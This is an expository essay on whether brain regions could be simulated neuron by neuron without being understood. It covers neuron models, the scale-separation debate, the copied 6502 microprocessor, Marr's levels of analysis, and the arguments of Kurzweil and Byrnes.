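# Brute-force simulation of brain regions as an alternative to understanding them, and the compute it would require

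## Neurons, simulations and what it means to understand a brain region

A brute-force simulation of a brain region is a computer model that reproduces the region's parts in detail and runs them forward in time, even though its builders do not know how those parts produce what the region does. Engineers more often use reverse-engineering, which means working out the principle behind a device and then building something else that uses it. Brute force would be attractive if the brain's principles were very hard to find and computers kept getting faster. Whether it could work depends on what the parts are, how well a computer model can represent them, and what "understanding" a region means.

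### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and input from other neurons raises or lowers it. If the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms (ions) flow through them, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, mostly at its branching input fibres, called dendrites. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus.

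Synapses change with use, and most neuroscientists think the lasting changes, called plasticity, underlie learning and memory. In one well-studied form, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for copying entire brains into software, Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that a copy without any synaptic change would be a "severely confused mind", unable to form new long-term memories. In neuromodulation, slow chemical signals such as dopamine change how whole populations of neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently at different times. Most brain models still leave out neuromodulation.

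A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, through which synapses. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest dense reconstruction of it that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and takes up only a tenth of its volume, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that, with so small a sample, the average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains by Roberto Lent's group gave 61 to 73 billion,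 but Lent still defended the figure of 86 billion in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

This disagreement hardly matters for estimating computation, because the number of synapses is much more uncertain. Estimates for the whole brain run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The bottom of that range looks too low, since the best count that Zanichelli and colleagues cite for the neocortex alone is 164 trillion, give or take 17%.

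### Models of a single neuron

Modellers can represent a neuron at several levels of detail. The simplest model that spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which descends from a proposal that Louis Lapicque made in 1907, nearly half a century before anyone had equations for the spike itself, as Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, points out. The membrane becomes a leaky capacitor: input current charges it, and the charge drains away. Write v for the voltage, v₀ for its resting value, I(t) for the input current, R for the membrane's resistance and τ for the time the leak takes to act. Then

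τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + R I(t)

and whenever v reaches a threshold ϑ from below, the program records a spike and sets v back to v₀.

A New York University teaching handout, *integrate and fire*, gives realistic values: a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −55, a resistance of 50 megaohms and a τ of 10 milliseconds. With these values, a steady current of 0.3 nanoamps raises the voltage by exactly the 15 millivolts between rest and threshold. At 0.4 nanoamps, the voltage rises toward −50 and crosses the threshold after about 14 milliseconds. With the handout's 4-millisecond silent period after each spike, the neuron fires about 56 times a second, at regular intervals. Neurons in a living cortex fire very irregularly, and the handout lists the model's regularity as one of its main faults, which noisy inputs can partly correct.

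The integrate-and-fire model keeps the summing of inputs over time and the all-or-nothing spike. It omits the spike's shape, and the changes in voltage and conductance that drive a real spike "do not form part of the model" (Burkitt, 2006, *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model*). It also omits the cell's geometry. A model with no spatial extent is called a point neuron.

Eugene Izhikevich's model of 2003 is still a point neuron, but it has a second variable, u, which stands for the cell's recovery after firing. Sağtekin and Schmitt (2022), in *Example*, a script that reproduces a figure from the original paper, code it as

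dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a(bv − u)

with time in milliseconds. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets it to a value c and adds d to u. By choosing a, b, c and d, a modeller can get regular firing, bursts, or the rapid repeated bursts called chattering. None of the four numbers corresponds to an ion channel. Sandberg and Bostrom reprint a scorecard in which Izhikevich counted how many features of biological firing each model can reproduce: 3 for the plain integrate-and-fire neuron, 21 for his own model and 19 for the far more physical Hodgkin–Huxley model. The scorer was also the inventor, but the table does make the point that a model can match a neuron's firing patterns closely while containing almost nothing of its machinery.

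Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. It treats the current through the membrane as the sum of three flows, through sodium channels, potassium channels and a leak:

C dv/dt = I(t) − G₁m³h(v − E₁) − G₂n⁴(v − E₂) − G₃(v − E₃)

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, each G is the largest conductance of that pathway, and each E is the voltage at which that pathway's current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows its own voltage-dependent equation. A spike arises from these equations, without a threshold rule, when the sodium gates open faster than the potassium gates can respond. The model therefore keeps the spike's shape, and a researcher can use it to simulate the effect of, say, a drug that blocks one type of channel, but its basic form still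 has no dendrites.

Compartment models include the neuron's shape, which point models leave out. The modeller cuts the neuron into short segments, gives each its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbours in proportion to the difference in voltage. A common guideline is to make the segments short enough that neighbouring voltages differ by only about 5%, which can mean 10 micrometres or less in heavily branched cells. Such a model can reproduce events that a point neuron cannot, such as a spike confined to one dendrite. It still omits the switching on and off of genes and most of the cell's internal chemistry, including the roughly 200 chemical species that researchers have linked to synaptic plasticity. Researchers still disagree about how much of this detail a working copy of a brain region would need.

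Extra detail adds computing time and can also make a model harder to understand. Gerstner, Naud and Paninski (2014), in *Nonlinear integrate-and-fire models*, note that detailed models of ion conductances match recordings very accurately but are hard to analyse, which is why many theorists prefer simple ones. A copy of a brain region at the highest available level of detail might be nearly as hard to understand as the tissue itself.

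A program that simulates a network typically repeats one short loop, no part of which refers to seeing, moving or remembering. At each time step, often a tenth of a millisecond, it adds up the spikes arriving at every neuron, updates each neuron's voltage using its equation, finds the neurons that have fired and sends their spikes on. If the synapses are plastic, it also adjusts their strengths.

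### Parts, rules and function

The mouse primary visual cortex is a useful example for distinguishing the kinds of knowledge involved. Many of its neurons respond most strongly to stripes at a particular angle or drifting in a particular direction.

A parts list for this region would give every cell's type, shape, position and ion channels, and the location and strength of every synapse. Nobody has the full list, but in 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science assembled an approximation for one column of the region, 400 micrometres in radius. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons so that the column has no artificial edge. Billeh's team estimated the cell types from anatomical data and inferred the connections from physiological measurements. Even a perfect connectome would leave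 gaps in the list. For instance, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that these look the same as working synapses in electron microscope images.

Update rules define how each part changes from one moment to the next, given its own state and its inputs. The neuron equations above are update rules, and so is the timing rule for strengthening a synapse. These rules are local, meaning that applying one requires only information about a cell and its immediate inputs, with no knowledge of vision.

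Functional understanding of a brain region means knowing what it computes and why its organisation achieves this. For the visual cortex, it would include knowing what the region extracts from an image, how its wiring makes a cell respond most strongly to one angle, and why its cells form distinct layers and types. Someone who knew this could say which parts are dispensable, or build a camera chip that does the same job without neurons.

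Sandberg and Bostrom hold that functional understanding is "logically separate" from the other two. In their view, researchers could know every component and interaction in a brain and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence. This seems right logically, but in practice the kinds of knowledge mix, as they did in the Allen Institute model. Its builders fed it through filters that imitate the input from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. They wired those filters to the cortical cells to give the tunings that earlier experiments had established, so they built in some knowledge of what the cells respond to. The team also gained some understanding by altering the circuit and comparing the results with recordings. This led to predictions about how the region is wired, some of which independent experiments later confirmed.

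### Simulation and emulation

In everyday usage, a simulation is any model run on a computer, and "brute-force simulation" uses the word in that sense. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished simulation in a narrower sense, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal steps at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues kept this distinction in 2025.

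The 2008 roadmap also states this formally. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when given the same inputs and a matching starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each state of one system is paired with a state of the other. Chaos complicates this, because even three neurons can form a system in which tiny differences grow until the two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

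Both sorts of model exist for the mouse visual cortex. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, until it could predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. Such models, fitted to recordings from particular brains, are often called digital twins. Wang's model is a simulation in the narrow sense, because its internal units do not stand for particular cells or synapses. The Allen Institute model is an attempt at emulation, because its cells and connections are meant to correspond to real ones. It falls well short of the standard Schons sets in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which requires, among other things, a verified wiring diagram, full plasticity and interacting neuromodulators. Schons thinks no existing brain model is fully biologically accurate.

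The distinction matters most in situations that are new to the model. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A successful brute-force simulation would be an emulation, which is why its advocates expect it to behave correctly in untested situations.

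### Measuring the computation

The standard unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, and an exaflop is 10¹⁸. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, uses the same unit to compare brains with computers. FLOP/s doesn't account for memory or the time chips spend passing data to one another, and either can limit a large simulation more than arithmetic does.

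The slowdown factor is the number of seconds a machine needs to compute one second of simulated brain activity. Schons describes a simplified model of a whole human brain that took about 10 hours on some 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 5 minutes of activity, a slowdown of 120. At that rate, simulating one day would take four months, which rules out most studies of learning. Computation was much slower in 1952, when working out one spike from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator, a slowdown of roughly ten million for one patch of membrane.

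There are three views on what such machines could achieve. Sandberg and Bostrom, like others who favour copying, hold that an accurate list of a region's parts and the right rules for updating them would reproduce what the region does, even if nobody understood how. Opponents in neuroscience argue that researchers must first work out the brain's principles, because otherwise they can't tell which details to copy or whether the copy is working. Other critics doubt that a lack of computing power was ever the obstacle, and expect that faster machines alone will bring intelligence no closer.

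## The case that copying the parts can replace understanding the whole

The argument for brute force starts with a part of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". They hypothesise that a database of low-level facts about a brain, together with its local update rules, would be enough to emulate it. Functional understanding might help researchers gather the right facts, but the emulation would run without it. Henry Markram's programme of building cortex from the bottom up rests on much the same idea.

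The argument resembles a proof by induction. Suppose a copy of a brain region starts in the same state as the original, and each of its parts follows the right rule, given its own state and inputs. After one step every part is in the right state, so every part receives the right inputs for the next step, and this repeats for as long as the program runs. Everything the region does, including things nobody has noticed yet, consists of these changes of state, so the copy does it too. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of coherent oscillations, in which many neurons fire in rhythm, and which may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct simulation of those properties will produce it, even if the programmers don't know the theory.

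In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an extreme case in which programmers emulate a brain particle by particle using the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. They would need no knowledge of biology and no theory of intelligence. Bostrom calls the case unrealistic, because no computer could run the emulation and no instrument could collect the data. But if brains obey known physics, and a computer can calculate that physics, then a copy could work in principle without anyone understanding how the brain functions. This leaves open whether a much coarser description would also work.

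### Four premises

The roadmap lists its assumptions one by one, and the main ones fit together as an argument:

1. Computability: a computer can calculate everything about brain activity that affects behaviour.
2. Scale separation: at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a description of the parts is self-contained, so that nothing below that level needs simulating.
3. Measurement: researchers can find out the state of the parts at that level, and the rules the parts follow.
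4. Computing power: a machine that people can actually build is large enough to run the model.

The copy works if all four conditions hold, and functional understanding is not one of them. Copying a single region also requires the modellers to supply realistic input in place of what the rest of the brain would send.

The computability assumption is that no ingredient of thought is beyond computers in principle. It is weaker than it sounds, because Sandberg and Bostrom allow for uncomputable processes in the brain as long as these don't affect behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known dissenter. Most of the disagreement about brute force is about other questions, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out in their roadmap that a computable process may still require far too much computation to be practical.

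Scale separation is the empirical bet. To state it exactly, write x for the full microscopic state of a piece of brain, f for the rule that gives its next state, and c(x) for a coarser description, such as a list of voltages and synaptic strengths. The coarser level is self-contained if there is a rule F such that

c(f(x)) = F(c(x))

This means that a modeller who discards the fine detail and then simulates a step gets the same result as one who simulates the step in full detail and then discards the detail. For a brain, the two results would only need to agree to within the brain's own noise.

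Some physical systems can be simulated at one scale without tracking the smaller scales beneath it. Physicists can simulate how the light in a laser grows and decays without following its atoms, and an emulator of an old computer tracks bits but not the currents that carry them. This doesn't work for turbulent fluids, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom think the brain might have a cut-off at the synapse, where a simple model of its effect on signals would replace its chemistry, or at the level where concentrations can replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that a simulation could model groups of neurons instead of single cells. They cite a 2008 finding that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which counts against the coarsest options. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if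 no cut-off exists above the level of atoms.

### Is there a level that stands on its own?

The economist Robin Hanson made the best argument for scale separation in a January 2011 blog exchange with the journalist Timothy Lee. Lee had argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed them. Designers specify which details matter, so the emulator's programmer can safely ignore the rest. The brain evolved and has no such specification, so modellers have to guess what matters. Lee expected small errors in their simulated neurons to grow, as small errors do in long-range weather forecasts.

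Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that brains differ from weather because their function is to process signals. A signal processor has to keep a dependable relation between its inputs and outputs, even though its matter can vary in vastly more ways than the signals do. This is possible only if the signals are largely insulated from everything else happening in that matter. Brains, unlike weather, evolved under heavy pressure to insulate their signals. Hanson's evidence is that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. A copy with errors of about that size would be good enough for most work.

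This makes it plausible that a small share of the brain's physical variables matters, but it doesn't identify them, and they could be molecular. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011), Lee objected that finding the key signals already requires understanding how the brain works. Hanson had cited the 200,000 people with artificial ears, but Lee pointed out that nobody made those devices by scanning an ear and copying it. Engineers knew what an ear does and had been turning sound into electrical signals for more than a century. Lee is right about the ears, which were reverse-engineered. Hanson's answer to the main objection was that the modeller needs a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell, which is much less than a theory of what the cells achieve together.

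The weather comparison also relies on too strict a test. Bostrom counts an emulation as successful if it can do intellectual work, even if it doesn't predict what the original brain would have done. A weather model that gets next month's rain wrong still produces realistic fronts and storms. Similarly, a copied brain could diverge from the original and still think.

Lee's other example was protein folding. Biologists knew the components and much of the chemistry, but Lee doubted that computers would predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within a lifetime. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the protein shapes in an international contest with high accuracy. This gives little support to brute-force simulation, however, because AlphaFold learned from known protein shapes and didn't simulate the folding.

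Others deny that a suitable level exists. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, argues that evolved brains have no clean layer like a computer's bits, and that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems* repeats that only a few of a cell's many variables matter to the system it serves. In a 2025 theory of consciousness, summarised by Closer To Truth, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call the brain's processing "scale-inseparable". A copy might behave correctly without being conscious, but if behaviour also depends on processes that can't be separated by scale, a neuron-level copy will fail. Hanson's argument makes such a copy reasonable to attempt, but only experiments can show whether it would work.

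### Measuring the parts and running them

The argument's measurement premise still requires some understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that researchers can understand the components at the lowest simulated level "well enough to enable accurate simulation". For a neuron-level copy, researchers would need to know a great deal of cell biology.

Mapping the wiring is the more promising half of the task. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimating that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years to map. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and human checking of the traced neurons another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. Researchers can expand brain tissue to twenty times its size so that light microscopes can resolve it, label each neuron with its own colours, and leave much of the checking to AI.

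Setting the parameters is harder. Even a simulated neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how fast it recovers after firing, and a detailed one often has millions. Wiring maps are made from dead tissue and don't determine many of these numbers, so modellers also need recordings from living brains. Schons considers the shortage of such data the main difficulty, ahead of storing or running the model.

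The computing-power premise depends on whether scale separation holds. A modeller who doubts that neurons are a self-contained level can model molecules instead, where scale separation is more likely to hold. But the model then has far more parts to measure and update, which makes the other two premises harder to meet. The argument works only if all three premises hold at the same level.

### Trading computation for insight

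Sandberg and Bostrom rank eleven levels of description, from whole functional modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Simulating a brain at a lower level requires less understanding but more computing power, by many orders of magnitude over the whole range. Basic mechanics is well understood, the biophysics of membranes is complicated, and what a brain area computes is probably more complicated still. The data needed also change, from a small amount of very complex information at the top to enormous lists of simple facts, such as the positions of molecules, at the bottom.

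The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described this trade-off in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), an essay for the website Edge. His estimate of the computing needed to match a brain, about 100 trillion calculations per second, assumed that efficient code would replace neurons a few hundred at a time. In the retina, for instance, a short program for detecting edges would replace one such group. But somebody has to invent that program, and then others for all the groups whose function is less obvious.

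Simulating every neuron would take more computing power, "maybe a lot", and would rule out shortcuts that cut across the network, but it would remove the need to search for algorithms. Given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, Moravec wrote, the problems of artificial intelligence would reduce to "merely instrumentally- and computationally-daunting work". More abstract programs might run on much cheaper machines, but finding them could take lifetimes of work by geniuses, or be beyond human ability.

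Moravec nevertheless expected robots that improve step by step under commercial pressure to succeed before neural simulation did. Fine-grained simulation would be expensive, it would raise ethical objections as it approached human scale, and its builders would understand too little to modify what they had made. Moravec cited a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist who analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones. The rule is that composing a circuit that behaves in a certain way is usually easier than explaining how an existing circuit does it. This is a reason to copy a circuit instead of analysing it, but it also means that people who have copied a circuit may be unable to change it.

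Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that whole brain emulation needs scanners, software that turns the scans into a model, and computers to run it, but "no fundamental conceptual or theoretical breakthrough". Better scanners and computers reduce the amount of theory the builders need. Progress on such equipment is easier to observe than progress towards an insight, so Bostrom expected this path to give more warning of success than artificial intelligence would. He also expected working copies of small animal brains to come before copies of large ones.

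He made one exception, for the case where good models of neurons arrive last, after the scanners and the computers. Researchers might then have a simulation that does nothing useful, like a brain in a seizure, until they correct the final error and it suddenly works. Before that, they might have no idea how many errors were left. If Schons is right that the parameters are the main obstacle, this is the case to expect, and it is uncomfortable for anybody funding the work.

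In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom preferred that the first builders of human-level machine intelligence know what they are doing, and did not think copying was desirable just because it was easy. He compared AI that borrows from biology to an exam answer copied from a classmate.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap claims that emulation needs only a small amount of insight. They write that it "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to decide which data are relevant, and some knowledge of higher-level behaviour to test the result. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book. He described a continuum in which the better people understand the brain, the less computation an emulation needs. In the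 same discussion Grace, who studies the future of AI, compared emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. She found it "perhaps telling" that she couldn't think of anything else that people try to copy in this way, though there was a good example from four years earlier.

### A microchip copied transistor by transistor

The MOS 6502 is a processor from the mid-1970s that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip, the 6507, ran the Atari 2600 games console. Engineers laid out the 6502 by hand. The magazine Archaeology (2011) reported that by the time anyone wanted to preserve the design, nobody knew where the original schematic was. In 2009 the graphics programmer Greg James bought two 6502s for $10 each and began recovering the circuit from the chips themselves.

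James dissolved the plastic casing with hot sulphuric acid, then photographed the chip as he stripped it layer by layer. He lined up the enlarged images and traced the shape of every wire, contact and patch of silicon. James and his colleagues Barry and Brian Silverman explain in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010) that simple geometric rules then gave the connections, because overlapping shapes in different layers show where wires join and where transistors lie. They made only 8 errors among more than 20,000 components and caught them all during the tracing. The result was a netlist, a complete list of what connects to what, which is the chip's equivalent of a connectome.

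A program runs it by changing the signal on one input, calculating which transistors switch, then which others switch in response, and repeating until the circuit settles. Nothing in the procedure refers to arithmetic or games. Yet when an enthusiast loaded the netlist into a programmable chip and plugged the chip into an Atari 2600, the console ran its games.

The people who traced the circuit did not need to recognise an adder, the circuit that sums two numbers, but they did need to know how transistors work and, at one point, how engineers use them. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that 3,510 transistors were captured from the images, but that the photographs missed the layer identifying another 1,018 of a different kind. The reconstruction team inferred these from the surrounding circuit, knowing that engineers use such transistors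 to hold a wire at high voltage until something pulls it low.

Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as if it were a laboratory animal. Its three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to these recordings and compared the results with the account of the processor that computer science students learn.

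One method was the lesion study, in which researchers damage a part and see what stops working. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay switched on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Effect of the fault | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No effect | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, which is one too many.) The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, but a lesion researcher might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 are specific to Donkey Kong. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had made a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers hit with a hammer and finds that the video card is necessary for video.

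The other methods worked little better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as a visual neuron's firing might, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording showed was directly involved in setting brightness. Activity averaged over patches of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A technique that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six components did identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but they explain very little about how the chip processes information.

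The study has limits as evidence about understanding. The simulator ran only 1,000 clock cycles per second, compared with about a million on the real chip, so the researchers analysed games only while they were starting up. They also used mostly classic methods. Jonas and Kording think experiments isolating a single operation would have helped, as would a theory that gave them reason to look for adders.

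The device is still a nearly ideal example for the copying view, because people copied it from its parts until the copy worked, while an extensive analysis of the same parts failed to explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom meant this when they called knowledge of the parts and functional understanding logically separate. The study gives less support to Schons's expectation that people will come to understand brains by building them on computers. Jonas and Kording had a nearly perfect copy and could record and alter anything in it, yet they made almost no progress in understanding it with the usual tools.

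### How far the chip resembles a brain

The 6502 satisfied the premises unusually well. Its designers built scale separation into it by making every signal either on or off, so the simulation could ignore the exact voltages. The transistor's update rule was known exactly before anybody opened the chip. Jonas and Kording stress how simple the hardware is, with one type of transistor that has three terminals and always gives the same output for the same input. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, all of which behave partly at random, and most have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor.

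Unlike a brain's wiring, the 6502's circuit does not change with use, so a photograph of it stays accurate however long the chip runs. The games it ran were stored on cartridges, which the researchers had as separate files. In a brain, the synapses both form the circuit and store what the animal has learned, and they change with use. A copy therefore needs the right synaptic strengths at the start and the right rules for changing them. An error in those rules would gradually corrupt the wiring on which every later step depends.

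The brain may be easier to copy than the chip in one respect. About 55% of the single faults that Jonas and Kording introduced stopped at least one game, so a copy of the chip has to be almost flawless. Hanson's examples suggest that brains tolerate far more damage, so a copy of one might still work despite many small errors.

But those errors would be harder to find. Programmers already knew the 6502's instructions, and anyone can see whether Donkey Kong appears on the screen. A patch of visual cortex sends patterns of spikes to other parts of the brain. A modeller who doesn't know what those spikes are for can compare them with recordings, but has no independent way to tell a harmless discrepancy from one that ruins the animal's sight.

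## The case for working out the brain's principles first

People who think a brain region's principles must come first regard this problem as close to fatal for brute force.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave this view its standard form. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, complained that his colleagues had learned much about single neurons "but deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any device that processes information:

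1. Computational theory: what the device computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
2. Representation and algorithm: the form in which information enters and leaves, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
3. Hardware: the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices instead of multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr wrote that these conditions define addition. (They need a further rule, such as that a one-cent item raises any bill by one cent, because cubing the prices, adding them and taking the cube root also meets all four.) At the second level, the register might use decimal digits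 and carry when a column exceeds 9. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps on very different hardware.

Marr thought the top level mattered most and that neuroscientists neglected it. Trying to understand perception from neurons alone, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone: "It just cannot be done." One has to know aerodynamics to make sense of feathers. Many of the cells that carry signals out of the eye, for example, respond to light in a small disc and are suppressed by light in the ring around it. An anatomist can trace the wiring that produces this response, but explaining why evolution settled on a disc and a ring of those proportions requires the mathematics of detecting changes in brightness.

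Marr's work with Tomaso Poggio on depth perception followed this method. Each eye receives a slightly different image, and the offset between matching points gives their distance, so the difficulty is deciding which points match. Marr and Poggio used two facts about the world. A mark on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each point in one image can have at most one partner in the other. Matter also holds together, so the offset should change smoothly except at the edges of objects. They then designed a network whose stable states are exactly the ones that obey both rules. They derived these rules from the physical world without examining neurons, and it's hard to see how examining neurons would have helped.

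The feather comparison is an incomplete objection to brute force, though, because an exact replica of a bird would fly even if its makers knew nothing about aerodynamics. The objection applies only when the replica is inexact, as every brain model so far has been, because the makers then have to decide whether a feather's stiffness matters more than its colour.

### Kurzweil's functional models

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic than most neuroscientists about how soon researchers would work out the brain's principles. Kurzweil (2006) argued that they were building mathematical models of brain regions about as fast as data arrived, because regions are much less complex than they appear. He counted about two dozen regions with detailed models. One of these models, of the auditory system, gave results very similar to those of human listeners in hearing tests, and a model of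 the cerebellum gave results very similar to people's in tests of learning a skill.

Kurzweil's main evidence that a simple design underlies the brain's complexity was the size of the genome. Kurzweil (2007) estimated that describing an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but that the human genome compresses to between 50 and 100 million bytes. He concluded that the brain's design is a billion times simpler than the adult brain, though his own figures give a ratio nearer to a hundred million. For the cerebellum, he said, the genome in effect specifies four types of neuron, wires them into one module, and repeats the module ten billion times with some random variation. He attributed the rest to learning. He compared this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image generated by a formula of six characters.

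The argument is flawed because a short principle can still take a long time to discover, just as the formula would be very hard to guess from the picture alone. The genome also works as a short description of the brain only in a developing embryo, which already contains the chemistry needed to carry it out. Kurzweil predicted that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain by 2030, and *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) describes his public argument with the biologist PZ Myers about this prediction.

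If researchers do find the principles, however, they could need much less computation. In a self-interview on the *About The Author* page of *How to Create a Mind*, his 2012 book, Kurzweil described the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. The lowest recognise things like the crossbar of a capital A, and the highest recognise irony or beauty. There is roughly one recogniser for every fifty neurons in the cortex, and a program needs to reproduce only what each recogniser does. Kurzweil estimated that matching human performance would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, far less than simulating every neuron in detail.

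He also said that the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to that of hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical technique he had helped pioneer for recognising speech. His theory of the brain deserves some suspicion because it so closely matches his earlier software.

### Why a failed copy is hard to repair

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms might work, made the most detailed case against copying the brain without understanding it in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. "Uploading" here means running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. Byrnes contrasts two programs that might do this. The first is a huge list of numbered neurons, each with its measured properties and connections. The second resembles complicated machine-learning software,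 with readable learning algorithms and variables with names like "value function". In the second program, only the stored results of the person's learning would be illegible.

Byrnes would like an illegible copy of a kind and clever person to be possible, because nobody could easily modify it. If people understood the code, they could enlarge the copy's cortex tenfold or replace its motives. But he doesn't believe anyone could get the illegible version to work.

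One of his examples is the reflex that releases milk during breastfeeding. While the young suckle, neurons in part of the hypothalamus fire a burst together every few minutes, which sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked these neurons, so Gareth Leng, a physiologist whose group studied them, wanted to know what synchronised them. Early experiments showed that oxytocin released within the brain played a part, but an explanation took another twenty years. In the model Leng's group published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and a second type of signalling chemical from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as input fibres, and the oxytocin spreads through the surrounding tissue. Even a perfect map of synapses would therefore not have shown how these cells were linked.

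Byrnes argues that a functional modeller could skip all this and write a rule that the cells produce a pulse every few minutes during suckling. He is right about this reflex, but the shortcut works only because the cells' function is observable from outside. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a patch of cortex whose output goes only to other patches of cortex.

Another example is the timing of taste aversion. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food. According to Byrnes, the aversion doesn't form if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. He cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex. A new taste starts two molecular processes in neurons there, both beginning 15 to 30 minutes later. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight.

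If a laboratory measures these neurons to find their update rule and assumes that a cell's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds, it will be unable to explain why two cells of the same type with identical recent inputs behave differently. In the earlier terms of scale separation, the coarse description c(x) omits a variable that affects the next step, so no rule F can be correct. A researcher who knew that the region helps an animal work out which meal made it ill would have good reason to look for a memory lasting hours.

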